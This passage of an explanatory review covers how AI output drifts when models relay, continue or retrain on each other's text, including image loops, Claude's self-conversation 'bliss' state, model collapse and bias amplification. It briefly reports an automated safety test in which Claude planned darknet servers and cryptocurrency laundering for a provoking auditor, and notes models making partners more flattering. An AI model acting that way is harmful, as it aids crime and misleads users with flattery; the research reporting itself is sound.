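The instruction also encourages the model to cut details. Someone passing on only the important parts of the library story would probably drop the 11 percent of residents who were undecided. A model asked to translate is not asked to cut anything, but it can distort a message in other ways. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had a small version of Llama 3.1 repeatedly translate an English news item into Thai and back. After ten rounds, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock fell from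 it and forced cars off the road. By the fiftieth, the rock had hit the bus, which received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. By the hundredth, the bus was a small car. The sum of money survived, as it usually did in the library story, but it had changed from a fine to compensation. Mohamed and colleagues also report that careful prompting can reduce such distortion but not eliminate it.

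Relayed text can also grow. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a running summary of a user's life that the model GPT-6 Luna kept rewriting over many sessions. The summary grew from 340 words at session 8 to 1,943 at session 50. A line about the user's favorite skincare brand moved from the middle towards the end, where a word limit eventually cut it off, so the fact was lost because of its position rather than its content.

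Few real messages pass through 100 models in a row, but much of the damage happened early. About half of the quotes and hedges disappeared within three steps, and anxiety changed to hope in only one. A news story could lose the name of a critic after just one model summarizes it and another adapts it for a newsletter.

### Why one study found negativity and another found hope

In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that ChatGPT kept more of the bad events in a story than the good ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara, however, found that Gemini made negative posts less negative. These results may not conflict, because the first team counted which events survived and the second rated the tone of the whole text. Suppose a summary of a story about a flight to Australia keeps the passenger with the nasty cold, drops the upgrade to business class and ends by saying that the traveler can't wait to explore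 Sydney. The summary would be evidence of negativity by the first method but might well be rated hopeful by the second.

The relayed library story hints at this. It keeps the warnings about delays and overruns but drops the director's praise and the 35 new jobs. But it also keeps the 62 percent public support, and it is only one text. Still, the relay that softened anxious posts could also preserve bad news. Breithaupt and colleagues proposed much the same explanation for the stable mood of their retold stories.

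The instructions probably matter too. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the same model that had preserved anxiety for 100 steps removed most of it once the instruction mentioned a human reader. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter story and named no audience. Other tasks can strengthen tone instead of muting it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised essays increased positive wording by 37 to 54 percent and negative wording by 24 to 38 percent.

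Chain length is a weaker explanation. ChatGPT's bias appeared in the first of three summaries, and anxiety also changed to hope in a single step. Disgust took longer to fade, but most of it was gone by the tenth step. Another 97 steps might have changed ChatGPT's stories further, but neither study gives a reason to expect a reversal.

It is also possible that newer models are more cheerful, since developers have changed how they tune them. Evidence from other models doesn't show a clear trend. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, AI summaries of Amazon reviews most often changed the tone from positive to neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the models that did this, is a close relative of the ChatGPT that Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested. When Llama 3.1 rewrote people's arguments for *CLEAR* (2025), the tone became clearly less positive in 46 percent of cases and clearly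 more positive in 27 percent. The original arguments were mildly positive on average, so this was mostly a move towards neutral.

A pull towards a calm, mildly positive tone would fit many of these results, because it makes very negative texts more positive and enthusiastic ones less so. It would also fit an older finding by Chuang and colleagues, which Perez and colleagues describe as a strong bias, not shared by people, towards factual information. This pull doesn't explain why Gemini left pure joy almost untouched, or why it turned so much anxiety into hope only when writing for a person. Those two results look more like a tendency to please the reader.

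## Open-ended loops: where models drift when they continue, converse or exchange images

A model relaying a news story has to stay fairly close to the original, but one continuing a story or chatting with a copy of itself on any topic has much more freedom, so its own tendencies can shape the result. To see where those tendencies lead, researchers have fed models' output back to them for dozens of steps, using text, images and conversation.

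### Rephrasing, taking inspiration and continuing

Perez and colleagues compared three instructions: rephrase a text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, using GPT, Llama and Mistral models and starting from news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. Software scored every text on length, positivity, difficulty (roughly, the years of schooling a reader needs) and toxicity (the probability that the text is rude or disrespectful).

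The freer the instruction, the less the final text depended on the starting one. Attraction, as measured by the attractor formula, was strongest for continuing and weakest for rephrasing. Part of this may be due to the loss of the starting text, which the formula also counts as strength. The instruction asked for only the new text, so in the "continue" chains the second model saw the first model's continuation but not the original.

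Toxicity clearly converged, falling quickly to almost zero. The other properties settled at levels that depended on the model. For example, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The two freer instructions led to a more positive tone than rephrasing did, which fits the drift towards hope in Gemini's relay. A model's first output was sometimes a poor guide to later ones. In the inspiration task, Mistral's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama's after one step, but after nine steps the Llama's were much less toxic.

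Perez and colleagues also compared the base and tuned versions of two models, Mixtral and the larger Llama. The tuned versions converged on shorter, more difficult texts. Toxicity and positivity reached about the same levels in both versions, although tuning strengthened the pull towards low toxicity. So the politeness doesn't seem to originate in tuning, and may come from developers filtering rude text out of the training data. But base models follow instructions unreliably, so the two versions may not have been doing quite the same task.

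### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes a loop between Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, and LLaVA, a model that describes images. LLaVA described each picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the prompt for the next one. The researchers chose 100 starting prompts to be as different as possible and ran each for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs. One prompt described a prime minister poring over strategy documents. Its pictures changed from a man in front of a newspaper to people reading in a library, and then to a luxurious red room.

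The final descriptions kept very little of the meaning of their starting prompts. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning and values near 1 mean unrelated, they were about 0.86 from their own prompts, almost as far as the prompts were from one another (about 0.90). Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night, and called the result "visual elevator music".

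Making LLaVA's output more random by raising its temperature from 0.1 to 1.3 increased the average change per round from about 0.13 to 0.22, but the same motifs appeared at every temperature.

The number 12 deserves less weight than the motifs. The sorting method will divide any collection into groups, and the researchers chose how many with a rule of thumb. The same rule gave up to 20 groups for a single temperature, though part of a collection can't contain more kinds of picture than the whole. Some groups are also very broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery", so the paper's claim that all runs reached "nearly identical visuals" is too strong. The researchers also asked LLaVA for "vivid, artistic terms", which may explain some of the storms and dramatic lighting.

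*Learning How To Ask* (2024) includes an example of how such drift can happen. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, so the generator has to make up the missing details. Starting from "a happy day", the pictures changed from a wedding photo shoot to a generic walk in a garden, and all of them still fitted the original words. If the made-up details are usually typical ones, each round replaces specific details with common ones.

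Loops can also settle quickly. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), which used images expressing different emotions, consecutive pictures were generally quite similar from the second round on. Small changes can still add up, and settled motifs don't always last. Hintze's team ran loops of up to 1,000 rounds and sometimes saw a sudden switch to another generic motif after several hundred rounds, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*.

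### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a safety report published in May 2025, describes a similar effect in conversation. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages.

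Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis, about nine tenths of the total, and most contained none.

When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. So the later stages depend partly on making the two models keep talking after they would have stopped.

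Claude also reached this state in automated safety tests that gave it a particular task or role. This happened within 50 turns in about 13 percent of conversations. One began with Claude planning darknet servers and cryptocurrency laundering for an auditor trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and ended with a short poem about a gateless gate.

### Newer models

Later Claude models drift elsewhere. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations per model:

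| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The 35 percent for Opus 4 is consistent with the earlier figure of 90 to 100 percent, since a conversation can touch on consciousness and still be mainly about something else. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55 percent of conversations with Mythos Preview ended in coherent loops of discussion about the conversation itself, rather than in bliss or strings of emojis.

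*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models from six developers, with five conversations of 60 messages each. A model judge sorted stretches of each conversation into six phases, of which the last two counted as spiritual bliss. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached those two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The pattern therefore isn't specific to Anthropic's models, and not all of them show it. The last phase is "symbolic compression", so a conversation that shrank to symbols without any spiritual content might also count as bliss.

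Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models finished conversations followed by survey questions about the nature of the world. The models became more likely to answer that nature is conscious and that truth is relative, and less likely to favor mechanistic explanations. The instructions that set up the conversation may have caused some of this, but the conversation itself changed more answers than the instructions alone. Models that hadn't reached the bliss phases also became more likely to say that nature is conscious. These changes happen without retraining, but they would disappear once the conversation left the model's context.

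*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 blog post, describes many models talking to themselves for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts. Each model ended up in roughly the same kind of loop whichever prompt it started from. In one much duller loop, from a conversation about climbing, both copies kept repeating that grades are local and that a different gym has a different scale. A reader questioned the set-up in the comments because the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to treat the conversation as one between two AIs from the start, though their stated instructions did not include that information.

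### Conversations between different models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between language models on 20 controversial topics, with one speaker supporting a position and the other opposing it. When both speakers were copies of the same model, their last messages settled into a range of meaning and style particular to that model. This also happened when the speakers had no side to defend.

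When two different models debated each other, their last messages were on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated itself. The figure ranged from 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Some of this closeness would arise even if neither model influenced the other's style or opinions, because two speakers in one conversation tend to discuss the same points.

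Some models were also influenced more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27 percent of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, less than any other model, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 percent. Ko and Geiping call GPT-4.1 nano highly malleable, but it appears in only one of the 17 pairings they list.

Better evidence comes from particular conversational habits, which spread more consistently than opinions did in these debates. A model judge found that Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began to do so too. GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite made their partners more flattering. When models were assigned sides, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they started on, while Grok remained strongly supportive. Without assigned sides, models settled at different levels of support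 and did not become steadily more extreme.

### What causes the drift

Nobody has a settled explanation for the drift, including the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, who discussed it in a 2025 interview, *Claude Finds God*. One possibility is that models drift towards whatever is common in their training data. Hintze makes this argument for pictures, telling Scimex that the common denominator in the training images is "what we take pictures of". This is plausible for cathedrals and landscapes but less convincing for hundreds of spiral emojis. It is also less convincing for the rapid changes between Claude generations, since the web presumably changed much less over the same period.

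Those changes fit better with tuning, which rewards models for being warm and agreeable. Two agreeable models may keep approving of each other because neither objects or changes the subject. Grok 4.1 had the lowest agreement score in Ko and Geiping's debates, and its successor, Grok 4.3, mostly avoided the bliss phases. But GPT-4.1 nano mostly avoided them too, even though it moved further towards its partner than any other model.

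Scott Alexander suggests a third factor, mutual reinforcement, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). If Claude has a slight bias towards consciousness and bliss, each message adds a little more of both for the next one to build on, until a barely noticeable bias takes over the conversation. This would explain why the drift grows, but the bias still has to come from the data or from tuning, so it complements the other two explanations.

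Experiments could separate these factors. If a base model continued a conversation between two AIs and also drifted towards bliss, tuning could not be the whole cause. To test agreeableness, researchers could pair Claude with a partner that politely disagrees or keeps changing the subject. To test reinforcement, they could show each speaker only the latest message, rewritten in a neutral tone, so that enthusiasm couldn't build up. For pictures, the most direct test would be to retrain the generator and the describer on different collections and see whether the lighthouses disappear. The describer may matter more than the generator. When Hintze and colleagues combined four generators with four describers, the choice of describer explained 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the content changed per round, and the choice of generator only 0.2 percent. However, this result concerns the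 speed of the drift, not where it ends.

Models from several developers reach the same spiritual state, possibly because they share training data or were tuned in similar ways. The newer models may also have learned it from published accounts of Claude's conversations, which would make it a product of recirculation.

### How much a closed loop resembles the web

A closed loop has one or two models, a fixed instruction and no new material. People rarely use chatbots this way, and having a person in the conversation seems to make a large difference. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing of Claude Opus 4 with real users and found 1,787 in which the model expressed extreme happiness. About 4 percent of those, or roughly 1 in 3,600 of all the conversations screened, were in a group centered on joyful explorations of consciousness, compared with nearly all conversations between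 two copies of the model. The gap is very large, although the screening would have missed calmer spiritual talk and other groups may have included similar conversations.

People interrupt, ask for something specific and stop when they have what they need. They also add new material, which in the anchoring example kept a favored idea from taking over. Different models can also partly offset one another's habits, except the ones they share. Closed loops are therefore better evidence of which way models push content than of how far content on the web will shift. They most closely resemble automated systems in which models exchange messages or revise one another's work with little supervision.

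Human involvement can also reinforce the drift. Someone who picks the most attractive of four pictures may well pick the stormy lighthouse. And some users have published spiritual ideas from their long conversations with chatbots, bringing them to readers who would never have had such a conversation.

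## Retraining experiments: rare content, stereotypes and political slant

When two copies of Claude drift into talk of cosmic unity, the model does not change, and the next conversation starts afresh. A change that came through training data would last. To study such changes, researchers train a model on text that an earlier model wrote, and repeat this over several generations. They use small models because retraining a large one many times would cost too much.

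### Train, generate, mix, retrain

In a retraining experiment, researchers train a model on human text and have it write new text. They then train the next model on that new text, either alone or mixed with more human text. After several rounds, they compare the latest model with the first.

Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large collection of text and training it further on a smaller one. Some researchers start each generation from a fresh copy of the original model, so only the data carry changes forward. Others keep training the same copy, so changes also build up in the model. The most important choice is how much human text to keep in the training data.

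### Collapse without human data

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. The researchers took OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into short blocks, had the model continue each one, and fine-tuned the next model only on these continuations.

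The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On real articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. In one example, the models were given a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

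Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Their models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. Errors also accumulated, so the models produced some text that the first model would never have generated.

Some of the loss probably came from how the models generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random, so unusual wording had little chance of reaching the next dataset even if the model had learned it perfectly.

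In the same paper, performance declined only slightly when every training round included a random 10 percent of the original articles.

### Keeping the human data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that collapse comes from throwing old data away, which is not what happens on the web. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size. The next model was worse at predicting unseen stories if this collection replaced the previous data, but did as well or better if it was added to that data.

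The researchers also tested whether the improvement came from having more data, by replacing the originals with an ever larger synthetic collection. Performance still declined, but more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the "real" data in this experiment, so it shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote them.

In one form of linear regression, a simple statistical model, the growth of error over repeated retraining depends on which data are kept. If each round's data replace the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times that of the first. If the synthetic data accumulate but the original data are discarded, the error grows roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches 2.9 after ten rounds and has no upper limit. If the original and synthetic data are all kept, the error stays below 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or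 about 1.65.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new human data after the start, whereas the convergence proof by Kevin Wang and colleagues assumes that some arrives in every round. Wang's team tested the effect of human data by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter GPT model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. The variety of word sequences fell almost to zero without human text but held up with 10 percent human text, which also let the model keep improving at predicting unseen articles. However, their proof does not directly cover cross-entropy, the measure of error that developers normally use to train language models.

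They also proved that a model can recover from early bias in the human data if developers improve how they collect it. If the skew in the human data shrinks in proportion to 1/t^q, where t is the number of rounds, the model approaches the correct distribution with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t^m. The exponent m is the smallest of q, the human fraction of the data and the model's own rate of learning. A small human fraction can therefore slow the correction even when the new human data are much better.

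*LLM Biases* (2026) reaches a less reassuring result with a mathematical model of AI agents that make choices for their users. Each round's training data combine fresh human choices with the previous AI model's choices, and repeated retraining makes the output more concentrated on a few options. This result is compatible with the convergence proof, which assumes that developers keep the data from all earlier rounds.

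### What happens to rare content

A model can avoid collapse and still lose rare content. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on 200,000 photographs of faces. When synthetic images replaced the old data, the models eventually produced the same face over and over. When synthetic images were added to the old data instead, the models still produced both men and women, but no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. The type of model they used tends to blur fine detail, so other image models might continue to produce glasses for longer.

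Suppose 5 percent of the original photographs show glasses, and the models never draw any. After nine synthetic collections of the same size are added, only 0.5 percent of the images show glasses, even though all the original photographs remain. If half of each new collection were new, real photographs, the share would instead approach 2.5 percent.

So as long as training still includes human data, rare content becomes rarer but can still be learned, and a better model might recover it.

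Average scores can easily miss this kind of loss. If a model gets much worse at predicting one document in a thousand and slightly better at the rest, its perplexity may still improve. Most studies that report stable models rely on such averages, or on the variety of word sequences, and don't check what happened to particular rare topics.

### Twenty generations of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia

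The human text in these experiments usually comes from one source, such as Wikipedia. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) compared five datasets: two of tweets, two of Reddit posts and one of Wikipedia paragraphs.

The researchers ran chains of 20 generations. Each generation started with a fresh base model, picked at random from four that had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. From the second generation on, each model trained on 4,000 texts drawn from a growing pool. The researchers then added another 4,000 texts to the pool, a fixed fraction of them from the model and the rest from people. They measured how much the generated texts varied in meaning, and had a larger model, Llama 3.3, rate their quality from 0 to 100.

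With the larger collection of tweets, almost nothing changed when one sixteenth of each new batch was synthetic. Variety and quality declined at one eighth, declined further at one quarter and leveled off at one half. Fully synthetic batches were hardly worse than half-synthetic ones.

The collections behaved differently, so one sixteenth is not a general safety limit. One set of Reddit posts lost a lot of variety and quality, while the other lost little. With Wikipedia, the largest losses occurred at intermediate fractions. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from synthetic text because it matches their predictions. At an intermediate fraction, a model would then learn little from the human text and mostly from a small amount of synthetic text. They reproduced the pattern in a toy simulation, but only when the model had a bias that the human data didn't share.

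To find out what makes some text more vulnerable, they divided four of the collections into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each, one with one eighth synthetic text and the other with one quarter. Clusters with higher-quality text tended to lose less. Clusters that covered a wide range of meanings also tended to keep their quality better, while clusters with a wide range of wording lost more. The finding about wording is uncertain because the measure used, self-BLEU, normally rises when texts repeat one another, and the paper does not say whether the researchers reversed the scale. If they didn't, clusters with more varied wording lost less.

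### Do changes spread between platforms?

Kovač and colleagues then trained models on a mix of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, and prompted them for each kind of text separately. They tested whether six properties of the human text from each platform predicted the losses on each platform. Of the 21 statistically significant effects, 18 linked a platform's human text to losses on that same platform.

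Half of the 36 possible effects within platforms were significant, compared with only 3 of the 72 possible effects between platforms. With the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about 3 or 4 significant results in 72 tests. The experiment therefore gives no sign that, for example, low-quality Reddit posts speed up the decline of generated Wikipedia paragraphs.

Ideas could still spread from one platform to another. The researchers tracked overall quality and variety, not particular claims. A model could keep Reddit's style out of its encyclopedia paragraphs and still repeat a false date it learned from Reddit. The instructions also named the platform each time, which makes it easier to keep the styles apart.

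### Political slant with an off-center attractor

In their last experiment, Kovač and colleagues made five datasets from US senators' 2021 tweets, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. They had Llama 3.3 score the generated tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

The effect depended on the political slant of the original human data. Datasets far to the left or right became more moderate. A moderately left-wing dataset moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one ended up left of center. Kovač and colleagues describe three regimes: bias shrinks, grows or reverses.

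A single attractor slightly left of center would produce all three. Suppose a chain moves a dataset's score halfway to 40. A dataset that starts at 10 ends at 25, and one that starts at 90 ends at 65, so both become more moderate. One that starts at 46 ends at 43, further left than before. One that starts at 54 ends at 47, so its slant reverses. These numbers are invented, but they show how two experiments, each with only one starting point, could correctly report opposite results, one finding that retraining amplifies political bias and the other that it reduces it.

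The share of neutral tweets rose, the shares of extreme tweets on both sides fell, and the shares of moderate tweets stayed roughly the same. The tweets remained political, so the models were mostly not changing the subject. When the researchers left out the neutral tweets, the shift to the left was stronger, which suggests two separate tendencies, one towards neutrality and one towards the left.

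Since every generation began with a fresh base model, these tendencies probably came from the base models. Chains that used only one of the four models gave similar results, though Falcon moved slightly further left than the others and Llama slightly less far. But the scores depend on where Llama 3.3 places the political center. If it places the center too far to the right, neutral tweets would score as slightly left-wing.

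### News articles that moved to the right

In an earlier experiment, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a shift in the other direction. For *Bias Amplification*, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each model then rewrote every article by continuing it from its title and from successive passages, and they trained the next model on the rewritten articles.

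A classifier trained on other news articles labeled 46.8 percent of the articles GPT-2 wrote before any fine-tuning as right-leaning and about 5 percent as left-leaning. After fine-tuning on the balanced human articles, the right-leaning share was 53.7 percent, and it peaked at 67.6 percent in the sixth generation. Centrist articles stayed at roughly a third during that rise, so the gain came almost entirely from left-leaning articles, which nearly vanished.

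Different base models may explain why GPT-2 moved right and Kovač and colleagues' models moved left. But GPT-2 also went well beyond its original slant, possibly because of how it generated text. Ze Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, in which the model makes no random choices, while Kovač and colleagues sampled at random. As in iterated learning, always choosing the most likely option can exaggerate a bias that random choices would only reproduce. Repeating the GPT-2 experiment with random sampling would test this explanation.

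The classifier may also have mislabeled the later articles. It labeled most human articles correctly, but later generations of GPT-2 produced increasingly repetitive and incoherent text, and nobody knows which label the classifier gives such text by default. The researchers found that the parts of the network that changed with the slant were mostly different from those that changed with the quality of the text. This supports their view that the changes in slant and quality have separate causes, but it doesn't show that the classifier judged the later articles correctly.

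Their conclusion about human data changed between versions of the paper. In the October 2024 version, both methods that kept human articles in the training data reduced the growth of bias as well as collapse. A later version added a test that began with only centrist articles, and in that test, keeping some of the human articles in every round did not stop the output from becoming even more centrist. The published version of December 2025 concludes that bias can grow even when collapse is under control, and supports this with simulations in which no information is lost through sampling.

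This agrees with the anchoring example, in which human data limit a favored idea's gain but don't remove it.

### Gender and occupation

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether retraining strengthens stereotypes about who does which job. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions, then trained it for five more rounds on biographies it had generated itself.

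The model generated the synthetic biographies in two ways. In the seeded version, it received the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a human-written biography and wrote the rest, so about half of the text was synthetic. In the few-shot version, it received three human-written examples and wrote a complete biography.

After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the person's profession and a related one, for example between nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers subtracted the percentage of women whose profession the model identified correctly from the same percentage for men. They combined the differences into one gap by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. They also gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects.

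The table shows the results when the same model kept training from round to round. In the control, it kept training on the original human biographies.

| Further rounds | Gap, human text | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, human text | MMLU, seeded | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 39.5 | 38.8 |
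| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 26.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | – | 32.1 | 24.6 |

The seeded gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while the gap in the control stayed between 11 and 13. The control model had just as much extra training, so this is good evidence that the synthetic text caused the increase.

Three professions account for most of the increase in the overall gap. By the fifth round, the model recognized female nurses 43 percentage points more often than male nurses, up from 9 points. When choosing between attorney and paralegal, it recognized male attorneys 49 points more often than female attorneys, up from about 20. It recognized female filmmakers 29 points more often than male filmmakers, up from 3. Without these three professions, the overall gap would have risen only from 13.2 to 14.8. The gaps for some professions, including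 rappers and interior designers, shrank.

In the few-shot version, the gap rose to 18.8 and then returned almost to where it started. The later drop probably reflects a loss of ability rather than greater fairness. By then the model's MMLU score was about what random guessing would produce, and it had also become worse at recognizing professions. A model that gives the same profession for everyone would show no gap between men and women, however inaccurate it was.

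The other stereotype tests also gave conflicting results. The score on SoFA, one measure of gender bias, doubled in the seeded version. Scores on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a nearly identical alternative, showed no steady trend. They were 57.8 percent at the start and 55.6 percent after five seeded rounds, although the paper describes them as generally increasing.

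### Does bias grow before ability falls?

Proskurina and colleagues present growing bias as an early warning of model collapse because they found that it appeared before clear signs of collapse. The table supports this only in part. In the first seeded round, the gap grew by almost 3 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. Over the next two rounds, the gap stayed the same while the score fell by more than 6 points. The largest increase in the gap came after that.

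But the falling MMLU scores may have little to do with synthetic text. After four further rounds, the score was 34.6 with human biographies and 33.8 with seeded ones. Repeated training on only short biographies seems to worsen a model's performance on academic subjects, whether the biographies are human or seeded. The gap differed more, at 12.6 with human text and 20.4 with seeded text.

A second set of runs, which restarted from the same earlier model in each round, supports the early-warning claim better. The seeded gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round with no drop in the MMLU score. After five rounds the gap was 17.9, and the MMLU score had fallen by only 3 points.

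The paper also reports that perplexity improved while bias grew. The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems that the model had not degraded, because the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text. Synthetic biographies are more predictable than human ones, so perplexity should improve even if the model is losing information.

In one example, a real biography describes a dietitian who studied in Italy, teaches Pilates and does not believe in diets. Given the same opening, the fifth-round model wrote that she worked at a private practice specializing in weight management. This version has obvious flaws, including implausible credentials and leftover web-page phrases such as "Read more", but it is also more generic and omits her rejection of diets.

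### A gender bias that settles

Bias doesn't always grow. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) started with 50 instructions, such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", and had Google's Gemma 2 write five new ones from each. They repeated this for three generations, the last of which had 6,250 instructions. They started from low, medium and high levels of gender bias.

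Kattamuri and colleagues counted an instruction as biased if its embedding was much closer to typical male examples than to typical female ones, or the reverse. The share of biased instructions rose from 8 to 11 percent in the low-bias chain, but fell from 18 to 13 percent in the medium-bias chain and from 27 to 20 percent in the high-bias chain. They conclude that the model has its own equilibrium, between 11 and 13 percent. Fitting the attractor formula to these three chains gives an equilibrium of about 12 percent, with roughly half of any starting difference from it left after three generations. Three chains are very few for such a fit, and the high-bias chain was still far from the supposed equilibrium when the experiment ended.

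A second measure, the share of stereotypical combinations of pronouns and jobs, rose from 47 to 58 percent in the medium chain, while the first measure fell. So whether bias grew or shrank in that chain depends on how one defines it.

This experiment is closer to a retelling chain than to the others here, because Kattamuri and colleagues never retrained Gemma. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes this distinction. When a fixed model repeatedly processes its own output, the variety of sentences can increase, and any drift comes from the model and its instructions rather than from new learning. The equilibrium fits Kovač and colleagues' political results, but the experiment doesn't show whether the equilibrium would move if a new model learned from the 6,250 instructions.

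### From small models to frontier training

The exact thresholds probably don't transfer to large models. About a quarter of web pages contain machine-written text, and tweets lost variety at that fraction in Kovač and colleagues' experiments. But they fine-tuned small models on a few thousand short texts, while leading developers train on a vast mixture that also includes books, code and older web pages. Larger models can also store more rare facts, so these experiments may exaggerate how quickly rare content disappears.

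Filtering makes the most dramatic failures unlikely, since any reasonable quality filter would remove the list of jackrabbits. But a fluent, generic biography would likely get through, as would one that adds to an excess of female nurses. Filters should therefore be better at preventing late collapse than slow changes in which ideas are common. They can also introduce bias, as when Ferbach and colleagues' seemingly neutral choice of clear pictures favored some subjects over others. Some traits may pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of them.

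Developers also generate synthetic text on purpose, and they can control it more than text from the web. They can check answers to math problems, ask for underrepresented subjects and balance examples. In Kattamuri and colleagues' experiment, adding gender-swapped versions of the instructions reduced one measure of bias by 91 percent on average, though another measure was higher. Kevin Wang and colleagues say their theory doesn't yet cover synthetic data made on purpose.

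However, control doesn't guarantee variety. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in a single round of fine-tuning on other models' answers. This result is more relevant to frontier training than results from retraining GPT-2 for ten generations, because it comes from the normal development of a modern model.

Most of these experiments ignore that the supply of human data can also change in response to the model. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a group of users that the model serves badly provides less data for the next model. According to a summary of recent research in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), such feedback can steadily amplify a bias in the model's preferences. The overall fraction of human text could then stay the same even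 as particular people stop contributing to it.

A more realistic test would train two models in the same way on the same filtered web crawl, but replace the machine-written pages with human-written ones for the second model. Researchers could then count how often particular ideas appear in each model's output, such as female attorneys, unrhymed poems or minor festivals, instead of relying on average scores. Even one round of training would show the direction in which machine-written pages already on the web shift new models, though detectors of machine-written text would miss ideas that people had picked up from AI and written down themselves.

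## Experiments on people: what they take up from AI and pass on

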